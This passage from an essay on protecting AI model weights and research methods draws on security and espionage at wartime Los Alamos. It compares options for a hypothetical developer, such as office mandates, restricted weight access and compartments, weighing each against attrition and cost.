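Oppenheimer let staff inside the fence at Los Alamos talk fairly freely. Anyone whose work would benefit from a document could see it, and no rule limited conversation, although he urged people to think before speaking. He also started a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical work. Groves complained that it revealed too much, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

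Los Alamos designed and made its weapons almost from scratch in less than three years (Goldberg 1995, *Groves and the Scientists*). Isolation from the outside world therefore need not stop fast research if the people who need each other are isolated together. It did more harm when it separated them, as when Groves barred discussion of engineering details and production schedules at other sites, even though Los Alamos needed that information.

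The laboratory also lost people because of the rules. Edward Condon, a leading physicist and Oppenheimer's assistant director, clashed with Groves over security and resigned within six weeks, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Edward Condon*. Others had stronger reasons to stay than an AI researcher would, because the country was at war and no rival laboratory was offering them more money to do the same work while living at home.

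The system failed to protect Los Alamos against insiders. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed information on the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist there, independently supplied material that helped to confirm it. David Greenglass, an army machinist, also spied. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that Groves's security forces caught none of them at Los Alamos, despite opening letters and monitoring calls.

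Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass had all entered the site legitimately and were more or less doing their normal jobs. Fuchs and Hall seem to have acted mainly out of political conviction, so offers of money or signs of debt would not have given them away. Fuchs's colleagues were astonished to learn what he had done. A courier, Harry Gold, carried material from Fuchs and Greenglass to Soviet officers, so the two men did not have to meet people the authorities were watching.

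Oppenheimer's openness may have let each spy learn more than strict compartmentalization would have allowed, but it may also be why the bomb was ready in 1945. Nobody can test either possibility. The spies do show that a developer could ban remote work completely, house its staff on site and still lose its most important ideas through a trusted researcher. Isolation may still have helped, since nobody knows how many outsiders the fences and censors deterred.

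### Comparing a developer's options

How much a restriction slows research and hurts hiring and retention depends largely on how many people it covers. For example, an imaginary developer might have 5,000 employees who each work at home two days a week. Of these, 2,000 know valuable research methods, and 50 need direct access to the weights.

| Option | People burdened | Home days lost each week | Routes it mainly closes | Main routes left open |
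|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five office days for everyone | 5,000 | 10,000 | Daytime calls and screens at home, many stand-ins | Malware, recruited staff, laptops taken home at night |
| Managed devices for everyone | 5,000, lightly | 0 | Attacks through personal computers | Authorised misuse, overheard talk |
| Weights open only to 50, with a second approver | 50, plus requests from others | 0 | Most thefts of weights through one person or account | Pairs of insiders, hidden code, leaks of insights |
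| The same, with weights work only in approved rooms | 50 | Up to 100 | Also home tampering and open sessions | Leaks of insights |
| Compartments for research methods | 2,000 | 0 | Loss of every method through one person | What members remember |
| All protected research in approved offices | 2,000 | Up to 4,000 | Also screens, calls and devices elsewhere | Recruited staff, conversations after work |
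| All protected research in isolated sites | 2,000 | Up to 4,000 | Also most attacks over the internet | Recruited staff, memory |

Requiring everyone to work in the office full time burdens the most people and does little about the attacks that threaten weights. Requiring only the 50 to work in approved rooms takes away at most a hundredth as many home days and protects the weights better. If Trip.com's gap in resignations applied to this developer, a five-day rule for everyone would cause about 120 extra departures in six months, while the same rule for the 50 would cause about one. The Microsoft evidence suggests that experienced people might be over-represented among those who leave.

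A developer could also pay a small group for the inconvenience. Van Dijcke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which workers valued hybrid arrangements at about 8% of their pay. At that rate, compensating 50 people would cost the equivalent of four salaries, and compensating 5,000 would cost 400. Researchers who could easily find a flexible job elsewhere might want much more, but even a 50% premium for the group of 50 would cost less than paying 8% to all 5,000.

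Counting only the 50 researchers who spend the day in a room without phones understates the burden somewhat. Yang and colleagues found that having remote colleagues changed employees' habits nearly as much as working remotely did. Similarly, the 50 become harder for the other 1,950 researchers to reach, and waiting for their approval may delay everyone's experiments.

Restricting only the small group leaves research methods exposed, but extending the restrictions to protect those methods is a much harder choice. Requiring all 2,000 people who know them to work in approved offices could, at Trip.com's rate, cause 48 extra resignations in six months. At the invented risk of 0.1% per person per year, an attacker would gain control of only about two of those people in a year. A compromised employee may send documents to a foreign state, while most leavers take only what they remember to a domestic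 competitor. But a developer worried mainly about commercial rivals could easily lose more insights through the resignations than the rule would protect.

Compartments avoid some of this because researchers can still work from home as often, but they also cut researchers off from useful ideas. A developer can limit that loss by restricting access only to methods that are both valuable and likely to stay secret for a long time. As in the ALPINE example, it could then require an approved office only for work on those methods and let the same person write ordinary code at home.
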